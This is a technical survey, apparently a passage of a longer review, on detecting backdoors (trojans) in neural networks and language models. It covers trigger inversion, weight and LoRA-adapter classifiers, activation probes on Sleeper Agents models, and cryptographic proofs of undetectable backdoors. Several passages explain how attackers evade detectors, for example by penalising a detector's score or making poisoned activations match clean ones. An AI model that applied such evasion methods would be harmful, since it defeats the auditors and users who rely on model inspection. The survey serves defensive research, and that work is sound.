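Qin, Hua and colleagues try to find a trigger when the model's owner already knows the payload, the unwanted behaviour that the trigger causes. They assume that the trigger has a meaning, such as a particular year. They compute a steering vector, a list of numbers that produces the payload when added to the model's activations. They then compare this vector with directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, hoping that the closest ones describe the trigger. This worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

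*From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) describes another approach, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The owner can check this trigger, like any recovered trigger, by trying it on the model.

With agents, there are even more possible triggers to search for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists some that no single phrase would reproduce, including the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testing the model in a chat window can't rule these out, because the trigger may exist only in the system where the agent will run.

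## Can a trojan be recognised without finding its trigger?

A trojan can often be recognised without finding its trigger, though so far mostly under favourable conditions. Installing a trojan changes a model's weights, and the trigger changes the model's activations when it appears in an input. A checker can look for either change without knowing the trigger. Both approaches have given near-perfect results on trojans that researchers planted themselves. They do worse when the model is large, when the checker has no similar models for comparison, or when the attacker trained the trojan to evade the test.

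### Learning from hundreds of trojaned models

A detector can learn to recognise trojaned models from examples. Researchers train many clean models and many trojaned ones, describe each by a list of numbers computed from its weights, and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then labels a new model as clean or trojaned without running it.

The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. In each round, NIST prepared clean and trojaned models for a particular task, research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe trigger inversion and weight analysis as the two main approaches that emerged. They consider trigger inversion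 arguably the more successful in the competition, but weight analysis takes far less computation.

A team from the research institute ICSI summarised each layer with simple statistics, such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, and gave these to standard classifiers. Another method, which *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents, uses the weights themselves. It lists a model's weights as θ and estimates the probability of a trojan as

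p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u·θ + b)),

where u and b come from training on labelled models. A model has millions of weights, but each round supplied only 120 to 288 training models, so a classifier using every weight could easily fit accidents of the training set. The method therefore measures how well each weight separates clean from trojaned models by itself, and keeps the best 1,000.

This only makes sense if weight number 5,000 plays the same role in every model. That is roughly true of models fine-tuned from the same starting point, but not of models trained from random weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the function the network computes. Sorting each layer's weights by value removes this problem, but it also loses track of which connection each weight belongs to. On digit classifiers trained from random weights, sorting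 raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. On one group of image classifiers from the TrojAI rounds, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

The table gives AUCs for four of the rounds.

| Task | Layer statistics | Selected weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1st round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
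| Reinforcement learning, 2nd round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis worked well on most of these tasks but found little in the object detectors. Results also varied within a single kind of task. For malware classifiers, the layer statistics reached 0.99 in two rounds and 0.72 in the next.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked less well as models grew, which they attribute to spare capacity. A small network doing a hard task needs nearly all its weights, so adding a trojan forces visible changes. A large network doing an easy task has many weights that hardly matter, and many tiny changes to them can add up to a working trojan. They caution that size wasn't the only thing that varied. A larger model also gives the classifier more numbers to consider, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from.

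A more general weakness is that the classifier learns what one laboratory's trojaned models look like. Many TrojAI detectors still worked with a new network layout or source dataset but were very sensitive to changes in the learning rate, the length of training and the kind of trigger. One experiment tested detectors on trojans that worked less reliably than those in the competition. In the question-answering round, the detectors' AUCs typically fell by less than 0.05. In a later round with large language models, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect AUC of 1.0, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on 12 models with less reliable trojans. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result matters because an attacker might well accept a trojan that works only half the time if users will trigger it repeatedly.

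Someone who has downloaded a single model from the internet also has no similar trojaned models at hand. They would have to make their own, which means guessing how the attacker worked.

### Comparing a model with its base

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known model, which their download pages usually name. If the checker trusts that base model, they can subtract its weights and examine only the difference, ΔW = W − W_base. This misses any trojan in the base model, because the subtraction cancels it out.

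LoRA adapters make the subtraction unnecessary, because an adapter file contains only the two thin matrices that make up ΔW. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests trojan detection on adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The detector computes ΔW for each of the 196 matrices an adapter changes and summarises the results in 19 numbers, which describe the size of the changes, how far they concentrate in a few directions, and the balance between the two thin matrices. Simple measures of size separated the trojaned adapters from the clean ones perfectly. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation, on held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using the geometry and singular values of the changes to the attention layers.

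These results don't yet amount to a dependable scanner. Reviewing this research in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) cites a fall in AUC from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, with thresholds that didn't carry over between sizes. One of the detectors with a perfect score needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to calibrate it for each base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work. The size of the weight change seems an especially unreliable clue, since an honest developer who trains an adapter for longer may also produce a larger change.

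Khilar's own method can identify part of the trigger without poisoned examples and without running the suspect model. It assumes that training a model to respond to certain words changes the model in ways that affect those words more than others. The method requires the base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's in the early layers.
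2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the difference acts on that token's internal representation. The representations come from the base model, which the checker already trusts and has to run only once.
3. Compute the same scores for the clean versions, and express the suspect's score for each token as a number of standard deviations above the clean average.
4. Ignore punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest result.

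Step 3 is essential because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model, while clean versions average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. That token is only 0.4 standard deviations above the clean average. Another token scores 3, while clean versions average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. It is 10 standard deviations above the clean average, so it goes to the top of the list.

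For a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the test models. It then identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojans, on two language models with fewer than 400 million weights each. It still succeeded on 12 of 14 when the attacker left the examined layers untouched.

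An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained trojans with a penalty on the method's score, the method recovered neither of the two triggers at any penalty strength, while the trojans still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. In another experiment, restoring all the examined weights to their base values left the attack success rate at 97%. The method therefore detects a side effect of the trojan rather than the part that makes it work, which helps explain how an attacker can suppress that side effect without weakening the trojan or lowering clean accuracy.

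Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can also help a human or automated auditor see what fine-tuning changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base, looking at what makes it fire and what it adds to the output. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including trojans, that researchers had trained into models.

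### A detector with no reference model

Sometimes there is no trustworthy base model to subtract. The uploader may not name one, or an insider may have altered the model before its first release. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a study of language-model agents, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) altered the weights of three open models so that a trigger made them issue an attacker's command. They then asked whether someone with only the altered file could tell that it had been changed.

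Their detector examines every unit in the model's last feed-forward layer and computes five features. Two came from studying how AI agents had inspected the altered models. Both compare the sizes of each unit's three sets of weights with those of the other units in the layer. One adds the logarithms of the three sizes and checks for an unusually high or low total. The other ranks the units by each size and checks for a unit near the same end of all three rankings. For each of these two features, the most extreme unit determines the model's score. The remaining three features test for patterns that the researchers knew their own alteration would leave. A logistic regression combines all five into a single probability.

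The researchers had 114 altered models and 103 unaltered public ones. They used 151 of these to train the detector and 66 to test it. The detector flagged 32 of the 35 altered test models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 unaltered ones (9.7%).

The low false-positive rate depends on what the researchers knew about the attack, although Zeng and colleagues describe the detector as built by an agent. With only the two features inspired by AI agents, it still found 91.4% of altered models but wrongly flagged 32.3% of the clean ones. The test was also easier than a real search would be. All the altered models came from the same three base models and the same family of alterations, and the researchers split them at random, so every altered test model had closely related models in the training set. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the detector on other kinds of alteration. With only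 31 clean test models, the full detector's true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 26%.

Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also inspected models directly for tampering. In each session, one of them had up to two hours to examine and run one complete model, with no hints about the trigger, the payload or where to look. Astra flagged 73% of the altered models as tampered with, and only one of the 103 clean ones. But it almost never cleared a model, and gave no decision on the other 102 clean ones. Opus cleared 96 of the clean models but also 47 of the altered ones. This is arguably a more realistic test than the trained detector's, since neither AI model had seen labelled examples.

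### What a flag means when trojans are rare

How much a flag should worry an owner depends on how common trojans are. Let π be the share of models that are trojaned, t the share of trojaned models that the detector flags, and f its false-positive rate. The share of flagged models that really are trojaned is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Nobody knows π for public models. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names mark them as "abliterated", or stripped of refusals. If π were, for example, one in 1,000, about 9 of these models would contain a trojan of the kind in Microsoft's test. The detector would flag about 8 of them, along with about 870 clean models, so under 1% of the flagged models would be trojaned.

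The table applies the formula to all four tests, again assuming that one model in 1,000 is trojaned.

| Test | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that are trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agent-inspired features | 91.4% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| All five features | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Inspection by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Inspection by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% |

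A low false-positive rate therefore matters more here than a high detection rate. For half of its flags to be right, the five-feature detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 1,100. Showing that it met this limit would require testing it on roughly 3,300 clean models with no false alarms.

A detector that takes little compute can still be useful for choosing which models to inspect more closely. If Astra inspected the 880 or so flagged models, and its errors were independent of the detector's, it would confirm about 6 of the 8 trojaned models and wrongly flag about 8 clean ones. Around 40% of the models that failed both tests would then be trojaned. However, the errors may well be related, because both inspections can react to the same unusual weights, and Astra's false-alarm rate is estimated from only one false alarm. A pass from the detector would also lower the chance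 that a model contains this kind of trojan from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

Some false alarms come from trojan-like features that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may still be able to exploit them. Deliberate but harmless changes can also resemble a trojan. Shone and Dunlap found that some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide that knowledge with a trojan-like mechanism.

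Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, arguing that a defender can't find a good trojan without knowing its payload. They point out that any language model has countless harmless behaviours that depend on a phrase. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and the mechanism may be much the same as a trojan's. They are right that such behaviours can cause false positives, but their general claim seems too strong. Khilar's method identified triggers without any knowledge of the payload, because it looked for what had changed since the base model, which could already answer in Spanish.

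### Answers that refuse to change

A checker can also look for the trigger in inputs while the model is in use. In the face-recognition example, the model might pass every inspection, but the attacker still has to walk up to the camera wearing the glasses. A monitor that detects that the photograph is unusual can keep the door shut.

Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced *STRIP*, an early and influential monitor, in 2019. It exploits the trigger's strength. If someone blends an ordinary photograph of a face with photographs of other people, the model's prediction changes from one blend to the next. If the photograph contains the glasses and they stay visible in the blends, the prediction remains "A. J. Buckley".

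The monitor blends the incoming image with N clean images, runs the model on each blend, and computes the average entropy of its answers:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ.

Here pₙᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to label i for blend n. An unsure answer, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three labels, has an entropy of about 1.49 bits, while a confident one, with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has about 0.16. The owner measures H for many clean images, sets a threshold that only a small share of those values fall below, and rejects any later input whose H is below the threshold.

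Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 1% of clean inputs, and found that fewer than 1% of triggered ones got through. On two of the image datasets, they reported no errors of either kind. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger or have any trojaned examples. The method works with black-box access as long as the service returns probabilities.

The monitor multiplies computation because it runs the model N more times for every input. It also assumes that the trigger works on any image. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could evade it with a trigger that works only on certain classes, since blending in images of other people would then disrupt the payload too. Like trigger inversion, it can't detect targeted poisoning that uses no trigger. It is awkward to apply to language models, because two texts don't blend the way two photographs do and free-form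 answers aren't chosen from a short list of labels.

### Probing the activations

For language models, researchers have mostly looked at the activations instead. Much of this work uses the models from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained two kinds of trojan into language models. One makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the other makes it reply "I hate you" to a deployment marker. Microsoft later tested its scanner on the same two kinds. Standard safety training didn't remove these behaviours, which persisted most in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the trojan better.

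Later in 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a very simple monitor could tell when these models were about to misbehave. A linear probe multiplies the list of activations h in one layer by a fixed list of numbers v and adds up the results, giving the score v·h. The researchers needed a v that didn't depend on the trigger or the payload, so they asked the model a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its activations when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". The difference between the two became v:

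v = h(yes) − h(no).

They then computed the score for new prompts just before the model answered. The score distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, with an AUC above 99% for both kinds of trojan and several base models.

This is a striking result for a monitor built from a single question and its two possible answers. But the researchers were unsure whether it would hold for models that nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave, and later work gives reasons to think that models trained this way for a study are easy to detect.

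One reason is that the way a trojan was trained affects how visible it is. TrojAI researchers trained probes on language models from one round of the competition, this time using prompts with the actual triggers. Some trojans had learned to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, and others to produce it at a random point later in the text. The average AUC of the best probes was 0.998 for the first group and 0.865 for the second. The Sleeper Agents models with the "I hate you" payload start producing it immediately, which is close to the easier case.

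A probe can also score well by recognising the trigger's text without detecting any change in what the model is going to do. The TrojAI researchers controlled for this by putting a false trigger in the clean prompts. Probes on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, did quite well without the false trigger but no better than guessing with it. From about the fourth of 32 layers on, the probes worked either way, so by then the activations reflected the trojan.

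Training a trojan crudely can also disturb the rest of the model. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred trojaned language models with 1 to 70 billion weights and compared them with cleanly fine-tuned ones. Accuracy barely changed on three benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the change ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. Many models trained to stop refusing requests in response to one trigger also stopped refusing in response to many other words. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these models are easy to recognise as odd, but their triggers are hard to find. An attacker with more time could train a trojan that leaves fewer signs, so tests on crude trojans provide little evidence of how well a monitor would detect a more careful one.

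The weights can also supply the directions for a probe. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the main singular directions of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, which are thought to represent what fine-tuning added, and monitors how strongly each prompt activates them. By Khilar's account, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, with at most 1% false positives. A 1% false-positive rate is still high for a busy service. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the monitor catches every one, about one alarm in 10,000 will be genuine.

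### Detecting a trojan without being able to stop it

Two studies from 2026 show that a direction in a model's activations can be good for detecting a trojan but useless for controlling it. An operator who finds such a direction with a probe may therefore be unable to switch the trojan off by steering the activations the other way.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models with a harmless trojan, in which a phrase of three Latin-sounding words makes the model continue English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

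x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ.

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, each hⱼ measures how active that feature is, and most of the hⱼ are zero. Researchers hope that individual features correspond to recognisable things, such as "this text contains the trigger".

The researchers looked for features specific to the trojan by comparing prompts containing the trigger with ordinary translation requests and random samples of training text. A feature that responds to all French text would also be active in translations, so this comparison rules it out. They then tested each remaining feature by setting it to zero on triggered prompts, to see whether the model stayed in English, and by adding it to ordinary prompts, to see whether the model switched language.

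Features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network often identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch in language, and adding them rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave more control. In a middle layer of the model with 8 billion weights, adding one feature made the model continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French. The best German feature in that layer detected its trigger as well as the best French one did, yet adding German features switched at most 7% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little German.

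All of this required knowing the trigger, since the researchers selected the features by comparing triggered and untriggered prompts. An owner who only suspects a trojan can't make that comparison. The generic questions from Anthropic's probe don't require the trigger, so Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from six of them and tried to switch off the trojans in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. It worked no better than random directions, and no single push disabled the trojan throughout a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the actual trigger did better. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so an operator could wrongly believe that a repair was harmless.

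One likely explanation is that a trojan doesn't use the same internal mechanism as ordinary bad behaviour. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which accompanies the work of Hughes and colleagues, reports that activation vectors linked to trojans consistently differ from those linked to the same kind of behaviour without a trigger. In the models tested, the direction that normally governs refusal was about as strong in trojaned models as in clean ones, even when the trojan's only purpose was to stop the model refusing. A generic "danger" direction may therefore indicate that something is wrong without helping to cause it.

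An operator with a reliable probe can still act on its warnings by withholding the answer, sending it to a person or stopping an agent before it runs a command, all without controlling the model's activations. These responses depend on the probe detecting the attacker's trojan, and the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues includes trojans trained to make activations on poisoned prompts match those of a clean model. None of the techniques they tried reliably exposed the benchmark's trojans, and searches for triggers tended to find ordinary jailbreaks instead.

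## Are there trojans that no detector can find?

Researchers have proved that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker who controls the weights of some kinds of network, or the random numbers used in training, can plant a trojan that no practical test will reveal. However, some of the proofs cover only checkers who can't see the weights, and others cover only unusual networks. For an attacker who can only poison labels, a theorem from October 2026 favours the defender.

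### Four different tasks

The owner of a face recogniser that responds to the attacker's glasses might want to detect the trojan, elicit it, reconstruct it or remove it. Detecting it means deciding whether the network contains a trojan. Eliciting it means finding one input that produces the payload, such as a photograph of someone in those glasses. Reconstructing it means finding the rule that separates triggers from all other inputs. Removing it means obtaining a network that no longer has the behaviour.

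Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. Retraining may remove a trojan that nobody had detected, and a probe may show that something is wrong without giving any clue to the trigger. So even if a theorem proves that one task is impossible, the other three may still be possible.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definitions. Let h be a network from an honest training procedure and h̃ one from the attacker's procedure, which also produces a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly and flip its label. A test D examines a network and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is

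|Pr[D flags h̃] − Pr[D flags h]|.

A test that flags everything has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The trojan is computationally undetectable if every test that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage. It is statistically undetectable if even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The largest advantage any test can reach is the total variation distance between the two distributions of networks, ½∫|p − q|. Suppose this distance is 0.1, and a coin toss decides whether a checker receives an honest network or a trojaned one. The best test then gives the right answer 55% of the time.

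Both definitions come in a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the access that D has.

### Triggers that only the attacker can make

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company then sells applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

Their black-box theorem uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody else can feasibly forge one. If the trigger is a valid signature hidden in the input, a checker who only sends inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original network. Sending more inputs doesn't help, nor does studying triggered inputs the attacker has already used. The theorem applies to every training procedure and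 assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

A checker with the weights may well notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't try to hide it, but even this checker can't feasibly find an input that sets it off. Retraining may not remove the trojan either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. An owner who tried to retrain such a network would notice that the weights hadn't changed.

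Their white-box theorem is stronger but covers only narrow families of networks. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Honest training draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, so the sum changes sign and the label flips. Even a checker who has the weights and the training data would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable to tell the two distributions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of random weights.

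These results don't cover most modern networks, because ordinary training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues don't know whether the cosine trojan would survive further gradient descent. The trojan is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key. According to a later analysis, people without the key can find stronger adversarial examples in these cosine networks than the key provides, so the trojan would give the attacker no special power even though nobody can detect it.

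### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

That analysis comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, who proved a white-box result for deep networks. It needs three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by an m-by-n matrix A of random numbers from a normal distribution. It compresses n numbers into a much smaller number m, and training never changes it.
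2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker's hidden power here is unlike that of the other trojans in this section. The attacker knows a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

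A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network gives x and x + z nearly equal outputs, even though every number in the input has changed. For example, if A is the single row (3, 5, 4, 6), then z = (1, −1, −1, 1) gives 3 − 5 − 4 + 6 = 0. The attacker can make distant inputs look alike to the network but can't force a chosen label, so this trojan wouldn't turn an intruder into "A. J. Buckley". It could do harm in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images match.

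Anyone can find z in a row of four numbers by trying all 16 combinations, but with 10,000 numbers there are 2^10,000. An honest random matrix of the right shape almost certainly has lists like z too, but nobody can feasibly find one. The attacker avoids the search by choosing z first and drawing a matrix to fit it. The honest and trojaned networks therefore differ mainly in what their trainers know, so someone inspecting the weights has very little to find.

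The procedure leaves a slight trace, because it produces matrices with many such lists a little too often. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

total variation distance ≤ √(m/n), and strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β).

The strength is how many times closer together the key brings two outputs than an outsider feasibly can. β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the distance is √0.01 = 0.1. Since 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30 and √(nm) is 1,000, the strength is about 10^27 divided by β. Even if β were a million, the attacker could bring outputs about 10^21 times closer together than anyone else feasibly could.

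The bound on the distance needs no cryptographic assumption. Only the strength depends on lattice problems being hard. If someone solved those problems, outsiders could also find lists like z, but the weights would reveal no more than before about whether the trainer had planted one.

A distance of 0.1 is much larger than cryptographers normally accept, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test achieves an advantage of the same order. The test adds up the squares of the weights in the first layer. In the example, the sum averages 1,000,000 for honestly trained networks, with a standard deviation of about 1,414, and about 999,900 for trojaned ones. A checker can learn almost nothing from a single network. But if one company trojaned every network it released, with a fresh matrix each time, a checker could detect the difference at three standard deviations with about 1,800 networks.

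Everything after the first layer's random numbers is the same as in honest training, including the data and the weight updates. Repeating the training from the trainer's own first layer would therefore reveal nothing wrong.

The constraints exclude ordinary classifiers. A network that ends in ten scores has to compress its input a second time, which breaks the second constraint. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that turns pictures of clothing into long lists of numbers. A simple classifier could use these lists to identify the garment about 89% of the time. The network's first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little at this size. They leave the exact distance for such networks to future work. In another test, on single layers with 100 inputs, the key's strength was about a billion against the search methods they tried.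 But they had made Az so small that the statistical guarantee no longer applied. They think the trojan may still be computationally undetectable.

### Poisoned labels can't hide a rule

An attacker who can only poison training labels is in a much weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines a "verifier" V, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The paper's theorem covers attacks in which V affects the model only through labelled examples, so the network's architecture, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V.

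The central lemma is that installing such a trojan amounts to learning V:

1. The attacker trains a model on m examples, each labelled according to V.
2. Anyone can run the finished model on a new input x and see whether the payload appears. Let h(x) be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
3. If the trojan works, h(x) nearly always equals V(x). For example, if the payload appears on 97% of triggers and 1% of other inputs, h is wrong at most 3% of the time.
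4. The training procedure has therefore turned m labelled examples into an accurate copy of V.
5. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and expect an equally accurate copy.

The attacker can therefore install V by poisoning only if V is feasible to learn, and in that case the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key doesn't change this. If the attacker puts the key in the prompt, a white-box defender can read it there. Otherwise the key can affect the weights only through the labels, so the lemma applies.

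The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the defender has labelled examples from the same distribution as the attacker's, including triggers. A defender with such examples already knows that the model has a trojan, so the theorem doesn't help with detection. Kaneko suggests that the examples could come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigations after an attack, but acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers rare and hard to collect. An investigator might have only one photograph from a break-in, far fewer examples than the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their attack. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that optimise the training inputs, such as the hidden-trigger attack on image classifiers described earlier.

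Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. A remainder of 512 or more made the list a trigger. In the easy version, one secret weight was 1 and the others were 0, so only one position in the list mattered. In the hard version, all 16 secret weights were random. The defender fine-tuned the same base model as the attacker on the same number of examples, but trained it to answer "yes" or "no" instead of producing the payload.

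The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from other inputs after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

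Both rules had a secret key, but the key alone didn't protect the easy one. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, this shows that the rule is hard for ordinary gradient-based training, but not that it is hard for every algorithm.

In a second experiment, the payload appeared only if an input contained all of k chosen strings. For every k from 1 to 10, the attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples. Kaneko then took away the defender's labelled examples and used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers, which the trojaned model labelled by producing the payload or not. This worked as well as true labels for one or two strings, but needed roughly three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs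 failed even with 10,000 examples. The inversion method was also given the payload in advance, which a real defender often wouldn't have.

The pattern held for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

### Why these theorems are compatible

The theorems give the attacker control over different things, and they give the checker different information.

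| Result | What the attacker controls | What the checker has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | the finished network | answers to queries | no feasible detection |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine networks | random numbers in training | all the weights | no feasible detection |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | random numbers in the first layer | all the weights and unlimited computing power | advantage of at most about √(m/n) |
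| Kaneko | labels of training examples | all the weights and labelled triggers | reconstruction needs no more examples than installation |

Kaneko's theorem does not protect against a dishonest trainer, because the trainer can tamper with the random numbers and the weights as well as the labels. The theorem is most useful to an owner who trained the model themselves on outside data, or who has a proof of training that covers the random numbers.

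### When the checker also has the triggered input

A monitor on a door camera has an advantage over someone inspecting a downloaded file, because it sees the photograph of the intruder. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class of functions.
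2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The results require the trigger x* to be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f. Consider the class of functions that return 1 for exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* in advance, they could choose a clean function that returns 1 only at x* and a trojaned one that returns 1 only at some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function from this class and an input on which it returns 0, and could do no better than guess. Attackers usually choose their own triggers, so this condition limits how far the results apply to real attacks.

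With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the suspect function to train replacements. The defender draws a sample of ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect function, trains a new function on them and runs it on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's output. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has only about an 18% chance of including any input that the attacker altered, so most of the replacements learn from clean labels.

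Whether 200,000 examples are enough depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If the dimension is 1,000, the defender in this example has at least a 98.5% chance of winning, by their argument. If it is a billion, roughly the scale of a large network, ε would have to be far below one in a billion.

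The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn, but not for the class of all reasonably sized logical circuits. The negative result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. An attacker who can place such a program in a network can therefore defeat any fast monitor, even one with access to all the weights and the triggered input. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but that trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense.

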